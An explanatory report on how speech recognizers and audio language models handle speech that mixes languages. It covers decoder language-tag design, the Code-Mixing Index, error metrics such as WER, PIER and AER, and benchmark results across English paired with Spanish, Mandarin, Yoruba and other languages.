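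In 1980, Poplack distinguished switches from borrowings partly by pronunciation. "Leo un magazine" (I read a magazine) contained a switch if the last word sounded English and a borrowing if it sounded Spanish. By 2013 she had concluded that pronunciation varies too much in both to tell them apart. She now looks at grammar, and finds that most mixing consists of single words that immediately take on the grammar of the surrounding language, which she counts as borrowings. Myers-Scotton counts many such words as switches, so the two linguists could find very different numbers of switches in the same recording.

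Frequency estimates depend on that choice and on the speakers. Poplack's recordings contain about 28 switches an hour, while Deuchar's contain about four mixed clauses a minute. Both come from places where bilingualism is the norm, so neither figure represents bilinguals in general. Even among Poplack's 20 speakers, two switched only once each in two and a half hours.

### Where the choice of language takes hold

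When someone says "Book the flight para el viernes" to Voxtral Transcribe 3, the recognizer described at the beginning, the encoder turns the Spanish half into embeddings the same way as the English half. The system has not yet had to choose a language.

Mistral's design allows only one language tag, which must be chosen just before the first word of text. Three of the words are English and three are Spanish, so no single tag describes them all. If the tag is English, the decoder writes "Book", "the" and "flight", each of which fits the sound, the tag and the words before it.

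At the next word, the sound favors "para", but the tag and the three English words favor "for". Suppose the tag and the preceding words make "for" 1,000 times as likely as "para", and the sound fits "para" 200 times as well as "for". Then "for" is five times as likely, and the decoder writes "for" even though the caller said "para". Training has a similar effect on a real decoder if Spanish rarely followed English in the transcripts, although the decoder doesn't calculate the two factors separately.

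The tag doesn't remove Spanish words from the vocabulary, so a decoder can still write "para" if the sound is clear enough. Once it has, "el viernes" is easier to recognize because it follows a Spanish word. If this explanation is right, a recognizer is most likely to make an error at the switch point.

OpenAI's Whisper also begins its output with a language token. *Code-Switching in End-to-End Automatic Speech Recognition* (Agro, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025), a review of 127 papers, reports that Whisper's training data contained only one language at a time. It also describes an experiment in which Peng and colleagues (2023) put two language tokens at the start. Whisper transcribed mixed speech somewhat better with both tokens than with one, even though it had never received such a pair in training and was not retrained for the experiment. The single token must therefore cause some of the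 errors.

Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues compared five commercial recognizers in *Benchmarking Commercial ASR Systems on Code-Switching Speech* (May 2026). One of them, Microsoft's Azure, uses a separate classifier to identify the language at the start of each segment of speech, then treats the whole segment as that language. According to Microsoft's documentation, this design "doesn't support changing languages within the same sentence". Running the classifier at every segment instead of once per session lowered the average word error rate by 2 percentage points. That can help a caller who pauses after "flight", but Poplack's speakers seldom paused before switching languages.

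Google's Chirp 3 detects the language automatically but, according to its documentation, transcribes in "the most prevalent language". Deepgram's Nova-3 has no separate step for identifying the language, which avoids committing to one language early, but the decoder can still favor the language of the words it has just produced.

### Accents, scripts and scarce recordings

The sound of a word doesn't always indicate its language. One of Poplack's speakers pronounced "That's what he said" entirely with the sounds of Puerto Rican Spanish, roughly "da wari se". A classifier that relies on Spanish sounds could label the sentence as Spanish, and a recognizer that used the label would search for Spanish words.

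Treating similar sounds in two languages as the same doesn't solve the problem. Agro and colleagues report that Sreeram and Sinha (2020) gave Hindi and English a smaller, shared set of speech sounds. The error rate rose, apparently because more words had identical pronunciations.

When the languages use different scripts, even a correctly identified word can be written in more than one way. *AfriSwitch* (Ashungafac, Awobade and Olatunji, 2026) gives an Amharic example in which the transcriber wrote "professor" in Latin letters, although it is also an established Amharic word, ፕሮፌሰር. Three of four recognizers used the Amharic spelling. In Arabic, the script can change inside a word. Abdoli and colleagues quote an Egyptian sentence meaning "Call me on the mobile tomorrow", in which the Arabic word for "the" is attached to "mobile". If the training transcripts spell such words sometimes in one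 script and sometimes in the other, a recognizer has no consistent rule to learn.

Mixed recordings could train a recognizer to handle all of this, but few exist for most language pairs. Agro and colleagues found more than 38 datasets, and most languages appeared in only one. About 55% of the papers they reviewed dealt with Mandarin and English. The TALCS collection has 587 hours of speech mixing those two languages, while the Miami Bangor collection has 36 hours of Spanish and English, and a German-English test set has 3.4. None of the papers on Japanese and English used or released a public collection of real mixed speech.

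Some of the existing recordings are also less useful than they seem. A South African collection that pairs English with four Bantu languages contains 14.3 hours of speech, but only about 3.6 of those hours mix languages. The recordings come from soap operas, so the speakers were actors performing scripts.

### The Code-Mixing Index

Researchers need a way to say how mixed a recording is, since a test with one English word per sentence is easier to pass than one with six. The usual measure is the Code-Mixing Index (CMI), which Das and Gambäck proposed in 2014:

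$$\text{CMI} = 100 \times \left(1 - \frac{\max_i w_i}{n-u}\right)$$

Here *n* is the number of words, *u* is the number of neutral words, such as names, that belong to no particular language, and *wᵢ* is the number of words in language *i*. The fraction is the most common language's share of the words that aren't neutral. A sentence in one language scores 0, and an even mixture of two languages scores 50. If every word is neutral, the index is 0 by definition.

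Both of these invented sentences have ten words, made up of one name, six Spanish words and three English ones:

| Sentence | CMI | Switches |
|---|---|---|
| María dice que el meeting es para el new client | 100 × (1 − 6/9) = 33 | 3 |
| María dice que el viernes no puede, call her tomorrow | 100 × (1 − 6/9) = 33 | 1 |

The sentences mean "María says that the meeting is for the new client" and "María says that she can't on Friday, call her tomorrow". Both have the same index, but a recognizer has to handle three changes of language in one sentence and a single change in the other.

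The index also depends on which words count as borrowed. "Meeting" is common in the Spanish of many offices. If it counts as Spanish, the first sentence has seven Spanish words and two English ones, its CMI falls to 22, and only one switch is left.

Real recordings show the same weakness. Ashungafac and colleagues measured the Code-Mixing Index (CMI) and the number of switches in videos and podcasts in 16 African languages and varieties, mixed mainly with English. The utterance lengths and rates per minute in the table are calculated from their totals.

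| Language | CMI | Switches per utterance | Average length of utterance | Switches per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akan | 28.2 | 2.9 | 13 s | 13 |
| Swahili | 25.7 | 10.3 | 22 s | 29 |
| Luganda | 25.6 | 4.0 | 12 s | 20 |
| Amharic | 13.1 | 4.6 | 15 s | 19 |

Swahili and Luganda have almost the same CMI, but the Swahili utterances contain more than twice as many switches. Ashungafac and colleagues conclude that Swahili speakers alternate in short bursts and Luganda speakers in longer blocks. The Swahili utterances are also longer, which explains part of the gap. Per minute, the Swahili speakers switched about one and a half times as often. Akan and Swahili show such a difference more convincingly, since Akan has the higher CMI but less than half as many switches per minute.

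These figures can't show how common code-switching is in any of the languages, because the collectors chose the recordings for their code-switching. The index also leaves out which language supplies the grammar, whether the scripts differ and how strong the speaker's accent is, all of which can affect a recognizer.

### Recognizers designed for mixed speech

Agro and colleagues reviewed papers published between 2018 and 2024. Many of the designs in these papers delay choosing a language or let the recognizer revise the choice as the sentence goes on.

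One approach gives each language its own encoder. Lu and colleagues (2020) used a classifier to route speech to the encoder for its language, which keeps the two languages from interfering but makes the result depend on the classifier. Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a Mandarin encoder and an English one on large collections of single-language speech, then trained a small network to combine their outputs. Only this last stage needed mixed speech, which is a considerable advantage because so little of it exists.

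Yan and colleagues (2023) delayed the choice of language even further. Their system transcribes everything twice, once with each language's vocabulary. For the caller's sentence, the English version might end with "vee air ness" and the Spanish version might begin with "buc de flait". A third component combines both versions into the mixed sentence. An early wrong guess about the language does less damage because both versions are still available.

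Other designs label the language throughout the sentence. Shan and colleagues (2019) trained a recognizer to predict the language at every time step along with the text. For the caller's sentence, the labels would change from English to Spanish at "para". This worked better than predicting one language token at the start, a method they consider more suitable for people who switch languages between sentences.

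They also tried adding the training signal for language at different points in the network. It helped most in the part that links the decoder to the sound, and less in the decoder's internal state. This fits the example of "for" and "para", where the sound indicates a change of language but the preceding words make one seem unlikely.

Seki and colleagues (2018) put the language labels in the output, so the recognizer can write a new label whenever the speaker switches. They used one decoder for all the languages, with a combined alphabet. Agro and colleagues note that a combined alphabet increases confusion between letters that sound alike in different languages.

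Agro and colleagues cite a comparison in which models with a decoder did better on mixed speech than CTC recognizers, which follow stuttered speech closely and depend less on the preceding words. Those words can cause errors where the language switches, but they apparently help often enough to outweigh that harm.

Developers can also generate the missing recordings. Yu and colleagues (2023) machine-translated sentences, matched each word with its translation and replaced some words with their translations, keeping the proportions found in natural mixed speech. They then used a speech synthesizer to turn the sentences into audio. Adding these recordings to the training data cut the error rate for Mandarin and English by a relative 16%.

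Cruder ways of creating training data help less. Du and colleagues (2021) tested three: splicing recordings together, translating random nouns and verbs, and inserting random English words into Mandarin sentences. Each method alone did worse than SpecAugment, a standard technique that hides parts of the spectrogram during training. Combining all three with SpecAugment gave the best result. Random swaps can produce sentences that no bilingual would say. For example, the handbook chapter lists "Él [he] bought some ice cream" as unacceptable, although "Mi hermano [my brother] bought some ice cream" is fine. A recognizer trained on such sentences may learn to predict switches in the wrong places.

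No design is clearly best. Agro and colleagues list the best published results on nine collections, and the systems that produced them have no single method in common. Four build on Whisper, and few use language labels. None of the nine used a general multilingual recognizer without further training for the task, which suggests that training on mixed speech matters more than the choice of architecture. But the papers used different data and scoring rules, so their results can't be used to rank the designs.

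Training on mixed speech can also make a recognizer worse at each language on its own. Shah and colleagues (2020) reduced this decline by penalizing the new model when its predictions moved too far from those of the original. Their method beat ordinary fine-tuning on both single-language and mixed recordings.

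## What goes wrong when speakers mix languages, and how it is measured

A recognizer that fails on mixed speech often produces a fluent sentence in one language, so the mistake is easy to overlook. Nguyen, Won and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization for English-Mandarin Code-Switching Speech Recognition in Audio LLMs*, describe three failure modes of audio language models that transcribe a mixture of English and Mandarin:

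| Failure | What the speaker said | What the model wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Language omission | 我住 temasek poly 那边 (I live over by Temasek Poly) | 我住那边 (I live over there) |
| Translation instead of transcription | 我们都应该 pursue a healthy lifestyle (We should all pursue a healthy lifestyle) | The same sentence, all in Mandarin |
| Hallucination | 我们二月多有 valentine's day (In February we have Valentine's Day) | "ah month", 250 times |

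A voice agent could still act on the translated sentence, because its meaning is intact. Omitting the college's name does more damage, because it was the only part that indicated where the speaker lives.

Recognizers also replace words with similar-sounding words or syllables from the other language. One of the models, MERaLiON, transcribed "temasek poly" as 达马士科波利, a meaningless string of Chinese characters that sounds roughly like the name. Nguyen and colleagues count this as language omission too. *Code-switching Speech Recognition Under the Lens* (2025) reports that a recognizer wrote the English word "pumping" as a similar-sounding Mandarin word. When a speaker of English and Yoruba said "mo love airports, but mo hate flying" ("mo" means "I"), a recognizer called Parakeet wrote "Molov Airport Bomo eight flying".

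Recognizers can also write a word in the wrong script or spelling. In an Amharic recording that Ashungafac and colleagues examined, two of four recognizers wrote "Williams College" and "Yale University" in Amharic letters. According to *WaxalNet* (2026), Whisper may spell the English word "market" as "maketi" in Yoruba speech, while Meta's MMS recognizer deletes it. *CS-FLEURS* (2025) attributes much of Whisper's difficulty with mixed speech to having to write two scripts in one utterance. Whisper translated mixed speech into English nearly as well as single-language speech, which suggests that it often recovers the meaning of words it can't transcribe correctly.

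### Errors that word error rate hides or exaggerates

Most words in a mixed sentence usually belong to the main language and largely determine its word error rate (WER), so the score can look normal even when a recognizer misses every word from the other language. In one of Ashungafac and colleagues' recordings, a Swahili speaker describes plastering the walls of a building. Eight of the 29 words in the printed transcript come from English, including "plasta work" (plaster work) twice. Omnilingual, a recognizer that covers more than 1,600 languages, left out all eight, and its output contains no mention of plaster. It made 11 errors in total, for a WER of 38%, slightly better than its 39% average for Swahili.

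A good transcript can also have a high WER. Abdoli and colleagues found a Persian transcript that had the right meaning but a WER of 30.8%, because the recognizer had written English words in Persian script. Google's Gemini 3 Flash had a WER of 16.7% on a test of Mandarin and English, partly because it wrote traditional Chinese characters where the reference had simplified ones. Converting the characters lowered the WER to 9.0%.

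To allow for such differences, Abdoli and colleagues also used BERTScore, which compares the embeddings of words, so "feature" in Latin letters and "feature" in Persian script count as close. On Egyptian Arabic, the best and worst recognizers differed by 46.6 percentage points of WER and by 0.135 on BERTScore, which has a maximum of 1. They conclude that WER inflates the differences about threefold, but this comparison isn't valid because a point on one scale doesn't correspond to a point on the other. The two measures ranked the recognizers identically for Arabic and Persian.

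### Counting errors only on the words of interest

Ugan, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *PIER*, proposed the point-of-interest error rate, which counts errors only on chosen words. For mixed speech, these are normally the words that don't belong to the matrix language, which supplies the grammar. *Adapting Language Balance in Code-Switching Speech* (2025) writes the formula in the same form as WER:

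$$\text{PIER} = \frac{S_I + D_I + I_I}{N_I}$$

Here *N_I* is the number of words of interest in the reference transcript, and the other terms are the substitutions, deletions and insertions at those words. Ugan and colleagues give the German sentence "das mit den bots glaub ich nicht" (I don't believe that thing with the bots), in which "bots" is the only word of interest. Suppose two recognizers produce these transcripts:

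| Output | Errors | WER | PIER |
|---|---|---|---|
| das mit den **Booten** glaub ich nicht | "bots" has become "boats" | 1/7 = 14% | 1/1 = 100% |
| das mit **dem** bots **glaube** ich nicht | Two small errors in German words | 2/7 = 29% | 0/1 = 0% |

The first has the better WER, but only the second is about bots.

Ugan and colleagues found the same conflict in real recognizers. They tested the large version of Whisper with three language settings on telephone conversations in Spanish and English, then fine-tuned it on recordings that each contained only one of the languages.

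| Whisper's setting | WER | PIER (English words) |
|---|---|---|
| Detects the language itself | 29.4% | 36.4% |
| Set to English | 42.6% | 33.3% |
| Set to Spanish | 30.6% | 59.9% |
| Detects the language itself, after fine-tuning | 27.9% | 50.8% |

Fine-tuning improved WER slightly but made the model much worse at recognizing English words. A developer who looked only at WER would have released the new version.

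PIER can mislead in the opposite way. On a collection of Arabic and English speech, setting Whisper to English gave the lowest PIER of the three settings, 38.8%, but a WER of 104%, so the Arabic must have been almost entirely wrong. PIER is therefore useful alongside WER but can't replace it. PIER also depends on how the transcriber spelled the words of interest. In the Swahili example, Gemini wrote "external plaster work" where the reference has "extenary plasta work". A strict count would mark two of those three words wrong, although Gemini's spelling is better English.

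PIER can also measure errors separately for different kinds of mixing. In a collection of mixed German and English speech, Whisper got 30% of the standalone English words wrong and 45% of the words that combine parts of both languages.

### English and Yoruba at the switch point

*Beyond Word Error Rate* (Okocha and Grant, September 2026) tests six recognizer configurations and five audio language models on 2,000 short utterances that mix English and Yoruba. The average utterance has 8.5 words and 2.6 switches. Besides WER, the paper reports the share of words that each system got wrong among English words, Yoruba words, and words immediately after a switch.

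| System | WER | English words wrong | Yoruba words wrong | First word after a switch wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parakeet | 66.1% | 34.4% | 99.0% | 68.9% |
| Kimi-Audio | 66.2% | 32.9% | 97.5% | 66.8% |
| Canary-Qwen | 70.0% | 33.5% | 99.4% | 68.7% |
| Whisper large-v3, detecting the language | 74.8% | 46.0% | 96.6% | 73.0% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 137.1% | 57.7% | 98.8% | 77.2% |

Parakeet and Kimi-Audio have nearly the same WER, but Kimi-Audio made fewer errors just after a switch. The 2.1-point difference is small but unlikely to be due to chance. When a speaker ended a Yoruba sentence with "chalkboard", Kimi-Audio wrote the word correctly, while outputs from other systems included "chopboard" and "chopper".

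Okocha and Grant emphasize that the systems got 95% to 100% of first words wrong after a switch into Yoruba, compared with 40% to 53% after a switch into English. They suggest that the decoders are biased toward English and against switching into Yoruba. But the direction of the switch explains little, because the systems got nearly every Yoruba word wrong wherever it appeared. Most of the failure comes from the systems' inability to recognize Yoruba, and none of them was designed for African languages. The English words give a better estimate of how much a switch increases errors. The more faithful systems got 33% to 46% of all English words wrong and 40% to 53% of those immediately after a switch, which suggests that a switch raises the error rate by several percentage points.

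Ignoring tone marks and the dots under Yoruba letters changed the WER of most of the better systems by less than half a point, so these marks were not the main problem either.

Some of the audio language models failed at the task itself. Qwen2-Audio copied part of its instructions into about a third of its transcripts. A more direct instruction reduced this to 0.2% and lowered its WER from 136% to 103% on a subset of the recordings. An instruction not to translate raised its WER slightly.

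### African languages in videos and podcasts

Ashungafac and colleagues released the 61-hour AfriSwitch collection in August 2026 and tested five recognizers on 12 of its 16 languages. The researchers' employer, Intron, makes two of the five, Sahara V2 and V2.5. The table shows the WER for some of the languages and the average for all 12.

| Language | Sahara V2.5 | Omnilingual | Gemini 3.6 | ElevenLabs | Sahara V2 |
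|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 24.6% | 52.0% | 45.1% | 51.8% | 50.4% |
| Swahili | 34.1% | 39.2% | 36.4% | 39.0% | 43.3% |
| Afrikaans | 26.5% | 30.4% | 36.9% | 26.0% | 59.1% |
| Zulu | 49.3% | 48.2% | 50.8% | 62.0% | 81.0% |
| Yoruba | 45.5% | 70.3% | 77.3% | 74.6% | 89.7% |
| Luganda | 43.9% | 85.3% | 96.0% | 90.7% | 90.0% |
| Average of 12 | 35.9% | 51.5% | 55.1% | 56.5% | 59.9% |

Sahara V2.5 has the lowest average error rate by a wide margin. The paper reports that it has the best result in 10 of the 12 languages, but the paper's table shows 9. It still gets more than a third of the words wrong on average, and all five systems were given the main language of each recording. In a real call, an agent may have to identify the main language itself, which could raise the error rates.

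Ashungafac and colleagues attribute the high rates to code-switching because published rates for single-language recordings of the same languages are much lower. But those published rates come from different recordings, and videos and podcasts are often harder to transcribe than prepared speech, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference is due to code-switching.

### Commercial recognizers on Arabic, Persian and German

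Abdoli and colleagues (May 2026) compared commercial speech recognizers on 1,200 utterances that mix English with Egyptian Arabic, Saudi Arabic, Persian or German. The sentences came from transcripts of real conversations. Two language models helped select the most difficult ones, which recruited speakers then read aloud in a conversational style. The researchers work at Perle AI, which deploys Arabic speech recognition for business customers.

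ElevenLabs' Scribe v2 had an average WER of 13.2%, compared with 38.6% for OpenAI's gpt-4o-transcribe, 39.4% for Google's Chirp 3 and 43.6% for Microsoft's Azure. The gap was widest in Arabic. On the Egyptian recordings, ElevenLabs scored 13.1% and Google 59.7%. On mixed German and English, which share a script, ElevenLabs scored 1.8% and Google 4.1%. Deepgram's Nova-3 scored 5.0% on the German recordings, the only one of the four language combinations it supports.

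The paper also divides the utterances into four equal groups by difficulty and reports that the gap between the services grows as the sentences get harder. The difficulty score depends heavily on changes of script, so a German sentence can't score above 4 out of 10. The easiest group is probably almost entirely from the German set. ElevenLabs and Google scored 2.0% and 4.4% on that group, close to their results for German. The widening gap may have more to do with the languages than with how densely the speakers mix them.

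### Business requests

*CoSE-E* (Gupta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested eight systems on 1,212 requests to HR and IT support departments. The requests mix English with Spanish, French, Canadian French, German or Mandarin. A language model wrote the mixed versions, and trained linguists reviewed them. The lead authors work at ServiceNow, a business software company that has no system in the ranking. ElevenLabs supplied the synthetic voices, which may have given an advantage to its own recognizer, one of the eight tested.

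The answer error rate (AER) measures the practical effect of recognition errors. A language model writes three questions about each correct transcript, such as which computer has a fault. Another model answers each question twice, once from the correct transcript and once from the recognizer's. AER is the share of questions for which the two answers disagree.

| System | Spanish–English: WER | Spanish–English: AER | Mandarin–English: WER | Mandarin–English: AER |
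|---|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs Scribe v2 | 2.2% | 3.3% | 7.3% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2.8% | 3.1% | 9.0% | 5.9% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 4.2% | 2.7% | 4.0% | 4.1% |
| Whisper large-v3 turbo | 16.1% | 7.3% | 149.4% | 51.5% |

On Spanish, Qwen3-Omni had nearly twice the WER of ElevenLabs but a slightly lower AER, so its extra errors rarely changed an answer. The AER difference is small enough to be due to chance. Whisper did badly because, without a language setting, it often translated the mixed speech into English.

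Unlike AfriSwitch, CoSE-E has single-language versions of its sentences. Gupta and colleagues made 62 comparisons between mixed and single-language speech, leaving out Whisper. Mixing raised WER significantly in 63% of them but raised AER in only 15%. The systems were given the language of the single-language recordings but had to detect it in the mixed ones, so this difference, rather than the mixing, may explain some of the measured increase in errors.

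The errors that changed an answer often involved names and codes. A support agent can work around a misspelled verb, but it needs a computer's exact name to restart it. In one request, every system transcribed the computer names "host-2854" and "host-1375" correctly when the sentence was all English or all French, but corrupted them when the sentence mixed the two languages, with one output reading "host2win54". When mixing corrupted an important name or code that had been correct in the English version, AER got worse 44% of the time, compared with 5% otherwise.

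ElevenLabs' recognizer scored about 2% to 7% on synthetic business requests, 13% on Arabic, Persian and German sentences read aloud, and 56% on African videos and podcasts. A buyer can't infer from one of these figures how well the recognizer will handle another language or kind of recording.

### When the user selects only English

A system's settings can also make it lose a language. In *Beyond Word Error Rate*, Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues (2026) at heylemon.ai tested live dictation in October and November 2026. This is a separate paper from Okocha and Grant's, which has the same main title. They made 400 recordings by joining clips in two different languages, so the language changes between sentences rather than within them. They counted a language as lost if the system recognized less than 20% of its words.

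With only English selected, Gemini, Deepgram and a self-hosted copy of Whisper lost the other language in 86% to 99% of recordings. Selecting both languages reduced this to between 33% and 46%. OpenAI's GPT-Live-Transcribe, its hosted realtime Whisper and Meta's recognizer lost the other language in at most 20% of recordings, even with only English selected. The setting works as a filter in some systems and as a hint in others. Sentences in a single language should be easier to transcribe than sentences that switch partway through, so users who mix languages within sentences have even more reason to test the setting first.

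### Answering questions that mix Mandarin and English

*CS3-Bench* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models understand questions that mix languages, which a transcription test can't show. It puts 362 knowledge questions to seven audio language models in synthetic speech. The questions are in Mandarin but include English terms. For example, one asks which river rises in the "Taurus Mountains" and flows through Syria and Iraq (the Euphrates). Each question also has an all-English version.

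In the paper's table, six of the seven models lost 28 to 51 points on the mixed version. The paper describes these losses as 30 points or more, but three of them are just under 30. The seventh model, VITA-Audio, lost 12 points, but it had answered only 49% of the English questions correctly.

Mixing accounts for only part of this loss. A model may also answer less accurately in Mandarin than in English. There is no all-Mandarin version to test this, because Liu and colleagues chose questions that are hard to ask without English terms.

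The test also included 200 open-ended everyday questions. The seven models understood between 65% and 88% of them, as judged by a language model that checked whether each reply addressed the question. The knowledge questions were probably harder because they contain rare names, and a model that misrecognizes the name of a mountain range is unlikely to answer a question about it correctly.

A month later, *VocalBench-zh* (2025), from the same university and company, added newer models. The last column shows the mixed-language score as a share of the English score.

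| System | English questions | Mixed questions | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 76.8% | 42.0% | 55% |
| Kimi-Audio | 80.4% | 52.8% | 66% |
| Step-Audio-2-Mini | 61.3% | 35.6% | 58% |
| VocalNet2-8B | 74.0% | 48.9% | 66% |
| MiMo-Audio | 61.1% | 45.0% | 74% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 93.9% | 85.4% | 91% |
| Cascade of Whisper and Qwen3-8B | 72% | 48.6% | 67% |

Qwen3-Omni lost only 9 points and understood 96.5% of the everyday questions, so it has closed most of the gap. It is much larger than the other models, which helps with rare names. The other three newer models still lost 16 to 26 points. The cascade lost 23, so passing the question through a transcript doesn't avoid the problem. Neither paper tested the commercial voice systems of 2026. Developers have the most training data for Mandarin mixed with English, so Qwen3-Omni's result is weak evidence of how well models handle a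 question that mixes English with Yoruba or Luganda.

### Training models to prefer the mixed transcript

Nguyen and colleagues suspected that audio language models can often transcribe mixed speech but have learned to translate it. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers, one better than the other. For every recording, the better answer was the correct transcript. The worse one was a version in which a language model had translated all the words of one language (80% of the pairs) or only a short stretch (20%). For one pair, training reduces this quantity:

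$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r)}\right]\right)$$

Here *y_c* is the correct transcript and *y_r* the translated one. The probabilities *π_θ* come from the model in training, and *π_ref* from a frozen copy of the original. Both models receive the same recording and instruction. The function *σ* converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and *β* sets how strongly changes in the probabilities affect the loss. Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the correct transcript and halves that of the translation, the loss falls to 0.41 with *β* at 0.5. Training can lower the loss by making the correct transcript more likely, the translation less likely, or both.

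The training set had about 100,000 pairs and 567 hours of speech. Most of it was English and Mandarin clips that the researchers had joined together, and the rest came from recorded dialogues. The table shows the mixed error rate, which counts errors in Chinese characters and English words, before and after training. The first two tests use new recordings from the same sources as the training data. The third, SEAME, contains conversations from Singapore and Malaysia, none of which were in the training pairs.

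| Model | Joined clips | Recorded dialogues | SEAME (one of two test sets) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MERaLiON-2 | 32.0% → 30.4% | 25.4% → 22.6% | 25.8% → 25.6% |
| Phi-4 | 71.0% → 7.4% | 49.6% → 10.7% | 52.0% → 46.6% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 44.7% → 42.1% | 38.9% → 31.4% | 72.9% → 58.3% |

Phi-4's errors on the joined clips fell by 89.6%, which supports the idea that it could already recognize both languages. On SEAME the gains were much smaller, between 0.7% and 20% of the original error rate across both test sets, and Phi-4 still got almost half of the units wrong. Real conversations contain accents, quick switches inside sentences and local words, which a model doesn't learn to recognize by learning not to translate.

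For comparison, *Code-switching Speech Recognition Under the Lens* reports error rates of 10.3% and 14.9% on the two SEAME test sets for a fine-tuned Whisper. These results show how much room for improvement DPO left, but not that fine-tuning is the better method, because the training data differed.

Nguyen and colleagues didn't compare DPO with ordinary fine-tuning on the same correct transcripts, so the translated versions may have added little. They also didn't test the models on single-language speech, or check whether a model that has learned to avoid translation still translates when a user wants it to.

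### Training on the region's speech

MERaLiON gained least from DPO because it started ahead. Before DPO, its error rate on the SEAME set in the table was half of Phi-4's and about a third of Qwen2-Audio's. Its developers built it for Southeast Asia and had already trained it on a lot of mixed speech. The result fits the view that recordings from the region matter more than general ability in both languages, though some of the researchers who ran the test also helped develop MERaLiON.

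Ashungafac and colleagues draw the same conclusion from AfriSwitch, where Intron's update from Sahara V2 to V2.5 cut the average WER from 59.9% to 35.9%. However, V2 was also designed for African languages and had the worst average of the five systems, so a regional focus is not enough in itself. Intron credits targeted data and training decisions but doesn't describe them, so other developers can't tell what to copy. The update made results slightly worse in Akan, where WER rose from 34.5% to 36.7%.

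### Recognizing the English words before answering

Liu and colleagues tried to improve VocalNet-ML, the model with the largest loss on CS3-Bench. They first trained it on 19,400 mixed Mandarin-English conversations, 24,000 examples of spoken translation and ordinary spoken instructions. They then tested two additions separately. With "chain of recognition", the model writes up to four English words from the question before answering, and the software discards them before the user receives the reply. With "keyword highlighting", the model marks the English words in its own answer with special tokens.

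| Version | Knowledge questions correct | Everyday questions understood | English words wrong in spoken everyday answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original VocalNet-ML | 26.2% | 64.5% | 53.2% |
| Trained on mixed speech and translation | 42.0% | 86.0% | 22.7% |
| The same, with chain of recognition | 43.4% | 86.5% | 15.2% |
| The same, with keyword highlighting | 46.1% | 84.0% | 17.2% |

Most of the improvement came from the added data. Recognizing the English words first raised the score on the knowledge questions by 1.4 points, or five questions out of 362, which could be chance, but it had a clearer effect on pronunciation. With keyword highlighting, the model got 15 more questions right but understood slightly fewer of the everyday ones. Using both together made the results worse, probably because the English words in a question often differ from those in its answer.

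With chain of recognition, the model also did better on questions in a single language. Its accuracy on a set of English knowledge questions rose from 61.6% to 71.5%, and it improved in Mandarin too. Liu and colleagues didn't report how much the extra words delay the reply, though four words should take little time. Even the best version answered fewer mixed-language questions correctly than Kimi-Audio did without this training (46.1% compared with 52.8%). The researchers attribute the difference to Kimi-Audio's far larger training set, which covers more rare names.
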